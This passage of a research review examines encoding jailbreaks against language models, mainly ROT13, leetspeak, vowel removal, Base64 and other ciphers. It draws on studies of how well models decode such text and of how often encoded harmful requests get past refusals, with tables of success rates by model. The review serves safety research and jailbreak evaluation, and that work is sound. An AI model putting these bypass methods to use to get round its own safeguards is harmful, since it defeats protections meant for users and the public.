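Wei and colleagues print one of GPT-4's unclear replies to ROT13. Asked for websites selling unlicensed guns, GPT-4 listed websites offering unlicensed fonts and reminded the user to check the licence terms.

GPT-4 seems to have guessed "fonts" from context, much as a reader guesses at a word with its vowels removed. Shifting each letter in turn could never have turned the four letters of "guns" into the five of "fonts". GPT-4 correctly recovered most of the sentence, including "unlicensed" and "for sale", and "fonts" makes sense with those words because fonts have licences.

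This is also a case of partial reading, which the three-factor formula leaves out. GPT-4 had no reason to refuse the request as it understood it, so the reply doesn't show whether it would have refused the real one. If mistakes like this were common among the 20 unclear replies, they would support the view that reading was the main obstacle, but a single printed example can't establish how common they were.

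### The extra instructions in the ROT13 prompt

The same example shows a problem with the comparison. In their list of methods, Wei and colleagues describe the ROT13 test only as a change to the letters. In the prompt they print, however, they also told GPT-4 that the request was in ROT13, asked for the response in plain text, and told it not to print the decoded message.

Naming the cipher probably made the request easier to read, since the model didn't have to identify the cipher itself, but the ban on printing the decoded text probably made it harder. A model that writes out a sentence word by word can use what it has already written to work out the rest. Under the ban, GPT-4 had to decode the request and begin its answer without any intermediate text.

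The instruction not to print the message may also have weakened refusal, by stopping the model from first writing out the request in plain English. In one of the published Base64 examples, which had no such instruction, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded request and then declined to help with it. Similarly, Song and colleagues saw fewer harmful answers when models first transcribed and checked blurred text.

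The paper mentions no added instructions in its descriptions of the leetspeak and vowel-removal prompts, and it includes no examples of either. If those requests were sent alone, the ROT13 prompts differed from them in instructions as well as encoding. GPT-4's readiness to answer the ROT13 requests it understood, if real, could have come from the cipher, the ban on printing, or both. Testing ROT13 without the ban would have helped to separate these effects, but the researchers made that kind of comparison only for Base64.

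### Base64 and the effect of a more capable model

The Base64 tests give the clearest evidence in the experiment that a model can become vulnerable by becoming more capable. They compare a model that evidently couldn't read the encoding with one that could, though Base64 isn't one of the three respellings. As before, each cell gives harmful answers, refusals and unclear outcomes.

| What was in Base64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
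| --- | --- | --- |
| The request, with no instructions | 0 / 0 / 32 | 5 / 26 / 1 |
| The request, with instructions | 0 / 17 / 15 | 3 / 28 / 1 |
| The answer only | 0 / 3 / 29 | 2 / 30 / 0 |
| The request and the answer | 1 / 2 / 29 | 11 / 21 / 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer across all four tests. It also failed the unicorn question in all four, so caution can't explain the low number. When the researchers sent it a Base64 request about cutting down a stop sign, it apologized for not understanding the language and asked for a translation. GPT-4 passed the unicorn question every time and answered the stop-sign request in detail.

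Weaker safety training probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Despite this better record in ordinary use, GPT-4 was more vulnerable in the experiment, as mismatched generalization predicts.

However, GPT-4 still refused most of the requests it could read. When it received Base64 requests with no instructions, it gave 5 harmful answers, 26 refusals and 1 unclear answer, the same as for vowel removal. Its safeguards therefore usually worked on Base64, though less reliably than on plain English. GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers only when it also had to answer in Base64.

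The separate tests give little support to Wei and colleagues' conclusion that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the answer. With instructions included, GPT-4 gave 3 harmful answers when only the request was encoded and 2 when only the answer was, while Claude gave 0 and 1. The conclusion has somewhat more support if one instead uses GPT-4's 5 harmful answers to Base64 requests without instructions. The advantage of encoding both is much clearer, with 11 harmful answers from GPT-4 and 12 from Claude.

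A stronger attack widened the gap between the two OpenAI models. The researchers combined Base64 with several other techniques, including instructions about how to begin the reply. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 30 of the 32 requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 1 harmful answer and 31 unclear replies. The model couldn't follow the prompt well enough for the attack to work.

GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to some attacks and less vulnerable to others. One role-play prompt, for example, got 21 harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and none from GPT-4. The attacks that exposed new weaknesses in GPT-4 required an ability GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, particularly as these two differed in training as well as scale.

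The same change was much smaller with ROT13. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, unclear outcomes fell from 24 to 20 and harmful answers rose from 2 to 5. GPT-4 was only beginning to decode the cipher, which is why Wei and colleagues made their guess about GPT-5.

OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it replies, could follow ROT13 before GPT-5 was released. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI's paper on training models to reason about written safety rules, opens with an example. The user sent o1 a ROT13 request for help in hiding payments from the police, with nearly the same instructions as in the 2023 prompt, including the ban on printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the first letters one at a time, then the full request. It recognized that the user was asking for help with wrongdoing, identified the encoding as a probable attempt to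 get around its rules, and refused.

This example shows that a model can read ROT13 and still refuse the request. It doesn't show how often o1 refused such requests, because OpenAI chose it to illustrate a new training method. The ban on printing had less effect on o1 than it could have had on GPT-4, because o1 could decode the message in its reasoning without showing it to the user.

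## Experiments on whether models can read the altered text

Wei and colleagues had to use a model's replies to harmful requests to judge what it could read, and a refusal or an evasive answer could leave that uncertain. Other researchers have measured reading directly by giving a model encoded text, usually harmless, asking for the plain version and comparing it with the original. In the three-factor model, this test estimates only *R*.

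### Why a shift of 13 is easier than a shift of 2

All 25 shift ciphers are about equally hard for a person to decode by hand, because the method is the same for each. Anyone who can undo ROT13 can also undo a shift of 2, which is if anything easier because it takes less counting.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because pretraining teaches a language model to predict text from the internet, the model would do better at tasks that often appear online than at equally simple tasks that rarely do. People have used ROT13 on message boards for decades, but hardly anyone has a reason to write in a cipher that shifts letters by 2.

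To test this, they took 100 ordinary sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, encoded them with every shift from 1 to 25, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt named the shift and gave a worked example, so the models didn't have to identify the cipher. They also counted how often each shift appeared in C4, a large collection of web text.

| Shift | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | How common in C4 |
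| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82% | 0% | among the top three |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | about a sixtieth as common as ROT13 |
| 3 | 76% | 0% | among the top three |
| 13 (ROT13) | about 50% | 21% | the most common |
| Any other | under 3% | 0% | less common than 1, 3 or 13 |

The three shifts that GPT-4 could undo are the three most common in C4. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1 because it is the simplest example, and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. If difficulty depended on how many places each letter had to be moved, GPT-4's score for a shift of 2 would have fallen between its scores for 1 and 3.

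Frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's results, since ROT13 is by far the most common shift in C4 but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from C4, because ROT13 appears mostly on forums and the other two shifts mostly in explanations. Explanations may also be easier to learn from, because they tend to print the plain and encoded text side by side, while forum posts that use ROT13 to hide spoilers usually don't.

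The counts are rough, and they measure how often people mention a cipher rather than how much they write in it. The team searched C4 for names such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher", then removed false matches by hand, including a gene called ROT2. They had first tried searching for encoded words, but too many had other meanings. For example, "stop" with each letter moved back one place is "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. Even so, a gap between 50% and 2% on the same 100 sentences is far too wide to be chance, and the arithmetic doesn't explain it.

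McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later tested three models from other companies in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Gemini 1.0 decoded nothing, and Llama 3 scored near zero on every shift, with a small peak at 13. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it had probably learned something more general than a few familiar ciphers, but its accuracy also peaked at 13.

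This helps to explain why ROT13 became a jailbreak. Under mismatched generalization, an encoding must be common enough for the model to learn in pretraining but too rare for safety training to cover. ROT13 was just common enough for GPT-4 in 2023. With a shift of 2, the safeguards would have missed the request, but the model would also have failed to read it.

### Likely sentences and fluent misreadings

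GPT-4 also read ROT13 better when the encoded sentence was ordinary English. McCoy and colleagues made a second set of sentences by replacing some words with unlikely ones, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?". They made a third set by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones, whereas a program that shifted letters would have scored the same on both.

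Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. To choose the most probable plain text for a given coded text, a reader should compare candidates by

P(coded text | plain text) × P(plain text)

The first factor measures how well a candidate decoding fits the encoded text, and the second measures how likely people are to write that candidate. In ROT13, the first factor alone should determine the answer, because it is 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for every other candidate. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some weight to near misses, so it can choose a wrong candidate that people are more likely to write.

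Suppose the sentence about the bridge ended with "owl" ("bjy" in ROT13) instead of "own" ("bja"). Suppose also that a model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word was "owl" and 0.01 if it was "own", and that it rates "own" as 1,000 times more likely than "owl" to end the sentence. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.9 for "owl" and 10 for "own", so the model favors the wrong word by about 11 to 1. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the 0.01 would be 0 and it would pick "owl", however unlikely that word was in the sentence.

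Those numbers are invented, but McCoy and colleagues did test the sentence about the owl, and GPT-4 answered "own". They changed one word in each of their ordinary sentences in this way, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the expected word more often than the one in the code. In another case, names that "were chanted for security reasons" were decoded as names that "were changed".

GPT-4's ROT13 errors were mostly this small. Its answers differed from the correct sentence by an average of 3.4 single-character edits, compared with 68.4 for a shift of 10. The 51% score counts a sentence with one wrong word as a failure, so it understates how much of the text GPT-4 decoded. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 could decode almost nothing and instead produced text that is likely regardless of the input. For one sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper, it gave the start of Hamlet's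 "To be or not to be" speech.

In the 2023 jailbreak experiment, GPT-4 read "guns" as "fonts". This looks like the same kind of error, since a harmless word will often be more likely than a harmful one. The tendency to produce likely text also supports the suspicion that the twelve ROT13 requests with clear outcomes were not typical of the 32, because GPT-4 would have decoded predictably worded requests more easily.

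A model can misread altered text and still reply fluently, giving the user no sign that the reply is wrong. McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4, five of them on a cipher that shifts each letter by 10 places. Each time, they asked GPT-4 to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it always answered 1. Anyone scoring a jailbreak test therefore has to compare each reply with the original request, because the model may have confidently answered a different one.

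The surrounding instructions can also affect how a model decodes the text. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a decision influenced by the political climate as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." The prompt had mentioned ciphers and decoding, which evidently influenced the answer. A role-play story around an encoded request could bias the decoding in the same way, though this experiment didn't test that.

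GPT-4 was worse at writing ROT13 than at reading it. It correctly encoded only 21% of ordinary sentences, even though encoding and decoding ROT13 are the same operation. When decoding, GPT-4 could draw on its knowledge of what people usually write, but that knowledge helped little with encoding because the output looks like gibberish. A jailbreak that also required the answer in ROT13 would have relied on a task GPT-4 did badly.

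### Recalling a cipher and working it out

A model could decode ROT13 by recalling what familiar strings stand for, or by shifting each letter. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tried to distinguish these two methods in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They gave models single seven-letter words, ranging from common ones such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", encoded with all 25 possible shifts.

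GPT-4 scored zero on most alphabet shifts when asked only for the answer. Its average score rose to 32% when it was told to write out the decoding one letter at a time. Its difficulty was evidently with counting along the alphabet, not with arithmetic or spelling. It was nearly perfect when the same problem was posed in numbers, so that it had to subtract 13 from each number in a list and wrap round at 26. McCoy and colleagues had already found that it could spell 99.9% of 1,000 words that its tokenizer stores as single tokens.

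A model that decodes a shift cipher by counting through the alphabet should make more errors when it has more steps to count. Undoing a shift of *n* takes *n* steps backwards or 26 − *n* steps forwards, whichever is shorter, so a shift of 25 should be as easy as a shift of 1, and a shift of 13 should be the hardest. If each step were 99% reliable, the model would decode a seven-letter word correctly 93% of the time with a shift of 1 (0.99⁷) and 40% of the time with a shift of 13 (0.99⁹¹). GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, but it jumped at 13, where it should have been lowest. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. The models were apparently working out most shifts step by step and partly recalling ROT13 from memory.

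A comparison of GPT-4's written steps with its final answers supports this. Each row covers 100 words.

| Cipher and type of word | Steps right | Final answer right | Steps wrong but answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROT13, common words | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| ROT13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |
| Shift of 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Shift of 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |

With common words, GPT-4 often made a mistake in the steps and still gave the right answer, possibly by correcting "shrinqs" to "shrines". Nonsense words can't be corrected this way. When the steps for these words were faulty, only 1 of 79 answers was right with a shift of 4, but 19 of 84 were right with ROT13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode ROT13 directly, without the steps, and could fall back on this when the steps went wrong.

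They also tested whether GPT-4 could do the steps silently, by telling it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place. Its accuracy dropped back to about what it had been with no steps, so the steps helped only when it wrote the letters down.

The 2023 jailbreak experiment barred GPT-4 from printing the decoded message, so the model would have had to rely on recall alone. This probably explains some of its 20 unclear replies to ROT13.

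### Models that reason before they answer

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated their tests on a preview version of o1, which can write out the letters in its hidden reasoning. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. GPT-4's best score with a simple prompt had been close to o1's 47%.

For likely sentences, o1 was about as accurate with a shift of 12 as with ROT13, although ROT13 is over 100 times as common in C4. ROT13's advantage returned when the sentences were less likely. Even when o1 was equally accurate on both ciphers, it used far more reasoning tokens on a shift of 12.

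Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *CipherBank*. They wrote 262 short texts that people might want to encrypt, full of names, dates and passport numbers, and encoded each with nine ciphers. The models saw three examples of plain and coded text but were not told the name of the cipher, and an answer counted only if every character was right. One of the ciphers was Atbash, which is as simple as ROT13 but less familiar. It reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y.

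| Model | Built to reason first? | ROT13 | Atbash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 73% | 59% |
| o1 | yes | 60% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 55% | 1% |
| o1-mini | yes | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | no | 38% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 3% | 0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o could often read ROT13 but almost never Atbash, as one would expect of models that rely on recall. The reasoning models in the table could read both. Maskey and colleagues found the same contrast between Atbash and a shift of 3, the other famous shift. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini each decoded 90% of the shifted texts, but GPT-4o decoded only 17% of the Atbash texts, compared with 88% for o4-mini.

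Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception to this division because it did well on both ciphers without being a specialized reasoning model. Oddly, o1 and o1-mini did better on Atbash than on ROT13. Li and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often failed on the simpler tasks, and they suspect overthinking. Part of the difficulty was identifying the cipher. When the researchers told the models which cipher it was, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by about 32 points and Claude's by about 5. Naming the cipher in a jailbreak prompt may therefore change the result considerably.

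These newer models still guessed from context. They sometimes replaced a word with a synonym, which letter-shifting could not produce. Li and colleagues also added noise to the 40 most predictable texts before encoding them, so that context would help less. Claude's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%.

Maskey and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of extra tokens a cipher produces doesn't determine how readable it is. Morse code multiplied the number of tokens by 6.9, compared with about 2.5 for a shift of 3, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 96% of the Morse texts. It decoded none in the Bacon cipher, which writes each letter as a group of five As and Bs and multiplies the tokens by 7.9. Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to Morse being common in training text. Splitting a text into more tokens may make it harder for a model to learn to read,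 but enough training examples seem to make up for this.

### Leetspeak, scrambled letters and missing vowels

Leetspeak and vowel removal leave a model much less to work out than ROT13 does. Both keep most of the original letters, in order, and the spaces between words, so the model can fill in the rest from context.

In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encoded 50 harmful requests in several ways, including leetspeak, and recorded how many each model decoded. Few other studies have directly measured whether models can read leetspeak.

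| Model | Leetspeak | ROT13 | Each word reversed | Upside-down letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 98% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Three of the four models could usually read leetspeak, but only GPT-4o could read ROT13. The other three would not have understood the request in a ROT13 jailbreak.

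Models don't receive the shapes of letters, and the results for upside-down text are consistent with this. A person can make out both leetspeak and upside-down text, but Gemini 1.5 Flash read 92% of the leetspeak and almost none of the upside-down text. This is probably because people write leetspeak far more often.

These percentages are less exact than they look. GPT-4o decoded 98% of ROT13 requests here but 38% of ROT13 texts in *CipherBank*, where it had to identify the cipher and reproduce passport numbers. The requests here were harmful, so some apparent failures to decode them may have been refusals. Handa and colleagues also noticed that models often recovered part of a sentence and inferred the rest, so a model may understand a request even if it fails to decode it fully.

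In a separate test, the researchers took harmless sentences and replaced their characters with random ones before applying ten encodings, including leetspeak and ROT13. The success rate of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by an average of 22.75%, which shows that the models were again relying partly on context to read the text.

Keeping the original letters is not enough to make a text readable to a model. Reversing each word keeps every letter, but three of the four models still failed. *CipherBank* included a cipher that swaps each pair of neighbouring characters, so no character moves more than one place. Only o1 (32%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7%) got more than 3% of those texts exactly right. The swaps also moved spaces, which broke up the words, and the models had to work out the rule themselves. Leetspeak is easier to read partly because it keeps letters and words in their usual places.

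Models tend to read misspellings as the most likely text, much as they do with ROT13. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it instead. This tendency makes copying less accurate, but it helps a model understand a misspelled request. Odd spelling can still interfere with the task. In another test by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers less accurately when they were written in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD", than in lowercase. The capitals left every letter in place, and GPT-4 could evidently read the numbers, since its wrong answers were sometimes very close to the right ones.

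The evidence on whether models can read vowelless text is mostly indirect. The best comes from the 2023 jailbreak experiment, in which GPT-4 gave only one unclear reply to 32 vowelless requests. Bayes' rule suggests why this was so much easier than reading ROT13. When several words fit the remaining letters equally well, the choice depends entirely on which word is likely in the sentence, and a model can judge that without knowing a cipher.

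Training text also contains some words with missing vowels, because people drop vowels when they abbreviate. *Language Models for Handwritten Short Message Services* (2009), a study of French text messages, found that about 80% of the words shortened this way consisted of consonants with at most a few vowels left in, such as "bjour" for "bonjour". The other 20% began or ended with a vowel. A jailbreak that deletes every vowel removes the clues that these remaining vowels give. A list of such abbreviations that the study built from the vocabulary of the newspaper *Le Monde* covered only 22% of the ones people used, partly because greetings like "salut" are rare in newspapers. If people mostly shorten everyday words, a model will have seen few technical terms without their vowels and may be most likely to misread those.

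### Which limits from 2023 have gone

Strong models can now read ROT13. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could usually do so in 2024. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which tests whether models can judge when they need outside help, puts ROT13 in its easiest group of ciphers, other letter shifts in the middle group and invented alphabets in the hardest. This ranking is the designers' judgement rather than a measured result, but it fits the earlier experiments.

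Models are no longer limited to famous ciphers either, at least for ordinary sentences. o1-preview had largely overcome this limit by late 2024, and the recent models Rivasseau tested could hold a conversation in a letter cipher he had invented, which they can't have memorized from the web. GPT-4's trouble with decoding silently also matters less now, because many models can reason in hidden text or run code.

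Models still could not read some ciphers in early 2026. *Rashid* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to undo an unknown letter substitution in text from an unknown language, and the model failed even when explicitly told to decipher the text first. This is much harder than undoing ROT13. A shift cipher like ROT13 has only 25 possible shifts, while a 26-letter alphabet can be rearranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways, and not knowing the language adds to the difficulty.

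A bias towards likely text is the only weakness from 2023 that kept appearing in newer models, including o1 and those in *CipherBank*. Today's models are several generations newer and may make so few errors that this bias seldom matters for a short request. However, the small model Llama 3.1 8B read neither leetspeak nor ROT13 reliably, and a guard model of that size could have the same problem.

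For the strongest current models, then, *R* is probably close to 1 for all three respellings. If one of these models doesn't give a harmful answer to a ROT13 request, it most likely read the request and refused.

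## Later comparisons across encodings and models

The strongest models can now read all three respellings, but they may still refuse a harmful request written in one. Since 2023, several researchers have sent the same requests to several models in different encodings. Most tested leetspeak, ROT13 or another shift cipher. None of the main comparisons included vowel removal, so the 2023 counts remain the best evidence on it.

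### Different ciphers for different models

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 harmful requests in several codes and asked for replies in the same code. A program decoded the replies. The codes included Morse, Atbash, an alphabet shift of 3, and ASCII, a standard numbering of characters in which "cat" becomes 99 97 116. Human annotators read 50 replies per code and counted how many made sense as responses to the requests. GPT-4 judged whether each reply to the 199 requests about crime was unsafe.

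| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo: sensible | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe | GPT-4: sensible | GPT-4: unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ASCII | 48% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| Shift of 3 | 0% | – | 94% | 73% |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55% |
| Atbash | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Control with no encoding | 100% | 38% | 96% | 71% |

(A dash marks a code that produced too few sensible replies for them to report an unsafe rate.)

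Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are less safe in cipher. This was partly because GPT-4 could understand and reply in more codes. With ASCII, unsafe replies amounted to about 78% of sensible replies for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4, so GPT-4 seems to have been no more willing to answer the ASCII requests it understood. That comparison is rough, because the rates of unsafe and sensible replies come from different samples. But comprehension can't explain the whole difference, because in the control, which both models understood almost perfectly, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers nearly twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

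Claude 2 could also use ASCII. Of its 50 replies, 96% made sense and none was unsafe. Claude 2, Falcon and all three Llama 2 models could not understand the shift cipher. The results also depended on the topic. When the requests were in Chinese and written as Unicode numbers, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 11% of those about crime, compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Averaged over all 11 topics, GPT-4 had the higher rate, at 45% compared with 17% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

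These rates are far higher than GPT-4's in the 2023 experiment, where it gave 5 harmful answers to 32 ROT13 requests. But in addition to encoding the request, the later prompts also gave the model a role, explained the code and included three examples of harmful answers. The control in the last row of the table used similar instructions and examples but was entirely in ordinary English, and GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers 71% of the time.

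A further test helps separate the effect of the code from that of the prompt around it. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 68% to 2% for ASCII and from 71% to 1% for the control. It fell less for the shift cipher (73% to 26%) and Morse code (55% to 40%). The ASCII result therefore came almost entirely from the examples, as the theory of competing objectives would predict, while the shift cipher and Morse code seem to have weakened refusal by themselves.

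Yuan and colleagues also tried an invented letter cipher, which failed. They concluded that a letter cipher can't work unless it appeared in the model's pretraining data. This was true of the models they tested, but some newer models that Rivasseau tested in 2026 also answered harmful requests in invented ciphers.

### Twenty weak transformations

In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) tested whether the same requests succeed under every encoding that a model can read, as they should if safety training had one general weakness to encoded text. He applied 20 transformations, one at a time, to 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests, and tried them on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three Claude models. The transformations included leetspeak, ROT13, Base64, Morse code, reversing each word and writing every vowel three times. He could not include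 vowel removal because each transformation had to be reversible so that a program could decode the replies.

Many of the 20 transformations did poorly on their own. But on every model, the share of requests answered under at least one of them was much higher than the share answered under the best single transformation. Huang describes these combined rates as comparable to those from a second test, which tried up to 25 random combinations of transformations per request and got harmful answers to 84–91% of requests.

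The combined rate depends on how much the transformations' successes overlap. Suppose each of the 20 transformations succeeds on 10% of requests. If they all succeed on the same requests, the combined rate is also 10%. If their successes are independent, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Huang's results were evidently closer to the second case. He took this as a sign that different transformations exploit different weaknesses, in which case developers might have to deal with them one by one.

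There are two other possible explanations. A model may already be close to answering many requests, so that even a trivial change to the prompt occasionally makes it comply. Twenty harmless rewordings of the plain request might then have a similar combined effect, but Huang didn't run that comparison. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If GPT-4o mini, which judged the replies, had an independent 2% chance of marking each safe reply as harmful, 20 attempts would produce at least one false success for 33% of requests.

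A low success rate for leetspeak or ROT13 alone doesn't show that a model is safe from someone who can try several encodings. A ranking of encodings is also less meaningful because the encoding that works best on average may fail on a request where a weaker one succeeds.

### One model that could read the ciphers and seven that couldn't

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested eight models on 20 rewritten versions of each of 440 unsafe requests. Four of the 20 versions were in cipher. The table gives the percentage of requests fulfilled, for six of the models.

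| Model | Plain | ASCII | Caesar (a shift cipher) | Morse | Atbash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 42 | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The rates for plain requests are high partly because the set includes milder topics, such as legal advice, that many models don't refuse.

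GPT-4o was the only model that fulfilled more requests in any cipher than in plain English. It fulfilled about 70 more of the 440 requests in the shift cipher, a difference far too large to be chance. The other seven models fulfilled fewer requests in all four ciphers, usually almost none. Most of these models couldn't follow the ciphers and often produced nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal. This scoring can be misleading. Mistral 7B fulfilled two-thirds of the requests in plain English, so caution can't explain why it fulfilled almost none in cipher.

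GPT-4o's compliance also varied with its ability to read the encoding. In the reading tests by Maskey and colleagues, it could usually decode a shift of 3 but seldom Atbash. In this comparison, it fulfilled more requests than usual in the shift cipher and none in Atbash.

Ordinary misspellings, which are closer to leetspeak, changed the rate by −2 to +12 points, and by +5 for GPT-4o. Persuasive arguments in plain English raised GPT-4o's rate by 52 to 65 points, a much larger effect than any cipher had.

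### Leetspeak on small open models

In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) counted misreadings separately from refusals, as Wei and colleagues had done, but used many more requests. He tested five small models that anyone can download on 300 harmful requests, each in plain text and six altered forms. His leetspeak replaced six letters (A, E, I, O, S and T) with digits and added two emojis at the end.

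| Model | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, leetspeak | Misread, leetspeak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 8.3% | 84.3% |

Leetspeak reduced the rate of harmful answers on every model, from 22.9% to 2.4% overall, mostly because the models misread the requests. In Maddula's test, the five models gave 343 harmful answers to plain requests. When the same requests were written in leetspeak, the models misread 242 of them, handled 67 safely and gave harmful answers to 26. The other 8 replies were too garbled to label.

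Leetspeak counted as a successful jailbreak only when a model gave a harmful answer that it hadn't given in plain text. This happened in 10 of 1,157 opportunities, or just under 1%.

Leetspeak's digits caused some of the misreadings. In this version, "step-by-step" becomes "573p-by-573p", which Mistral 7B treated as a request for an image measuring 573 by 573 pixels. It did even worse with Base64, where it would generate a statement that it had decoded the text, followed by a recipe for tomato sauce or the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

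Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, misread only 3% of the leetspeak requests, so its drop in harmful answers came mainly from refusing more often. The leetspeak may have caused these refusals, but so may the emojis. When Maddula left the spelling unchanged and put the request inside a question with two emojis, Gemma 2's harmful answers fell to 0.3%, and it misread none of the requests.

The misreading rates are probably somewhat too high. A human annotator checked 29 misreading labels from the automated judge, all for replies to the three most heavily altered forms, and agreed with 19. Maddula also ran compressed versions of the models, which may read altered text less well than the originals. He reports a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, separately because its settings changed partway through. It misread only 4% of the leetspeak requests and gave 5 harmful answers out of 300, compared with 3 in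 plain text.

### Seven models and a faulty judge

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, seem to have found the opposite. In November 2026 they sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models, with 50 prompts from each of five families: direct requests, role play, hypothetical framing, instructions to override the safety rules, and obfuscation. They counted a reply as a success if another model judged it harmful or partly harmful.

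| Model | Parameters | Direct requests | Obfuscation | All five families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 46% | 72% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 4% | 60% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 4% | 62% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 0% | 56% | 26.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 14 billion | 0% | 62% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0% | 60% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0% | 64% | 17.2% |

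Obfuscation had the highest success rate of the five families, at 62.3% overall. Its 60% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. That model could read hardly any leetspeak or ROT13 in the tests by Handa and colleagues, and it gave only one harmful answer to Maddula's 300 leetspeak requests.

The category's mix of methods may be part of the explanation. It combines leetspeak, ROT13, Base64, pig Latin and spaced-out letters with requests that involve other languages, and Niloy and Rahaman don't report the methods separately. A model that can't read ROT13 may read French well, so the 60% could come mostly from the easier methods. With only 50 prompts divided among them, each method would have had few tests.

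The scoring probably matters more. The judge labelled only 25 of the 350 obfuscation replies (7.1%) as harmful. The rest of the successes were labelled partly harmful, meaning they had heavy caveats or missing detail. Without them, the result is much closer to Maddula's. Niloy and Rahaman describe their headline figure as provisional, because they haven't yet validated the judge and a preliminary check by a non-expert found far less harm. The judge, Phi-4, was itself one of the seven models under test, and it received only the first 500 characters of each reply.

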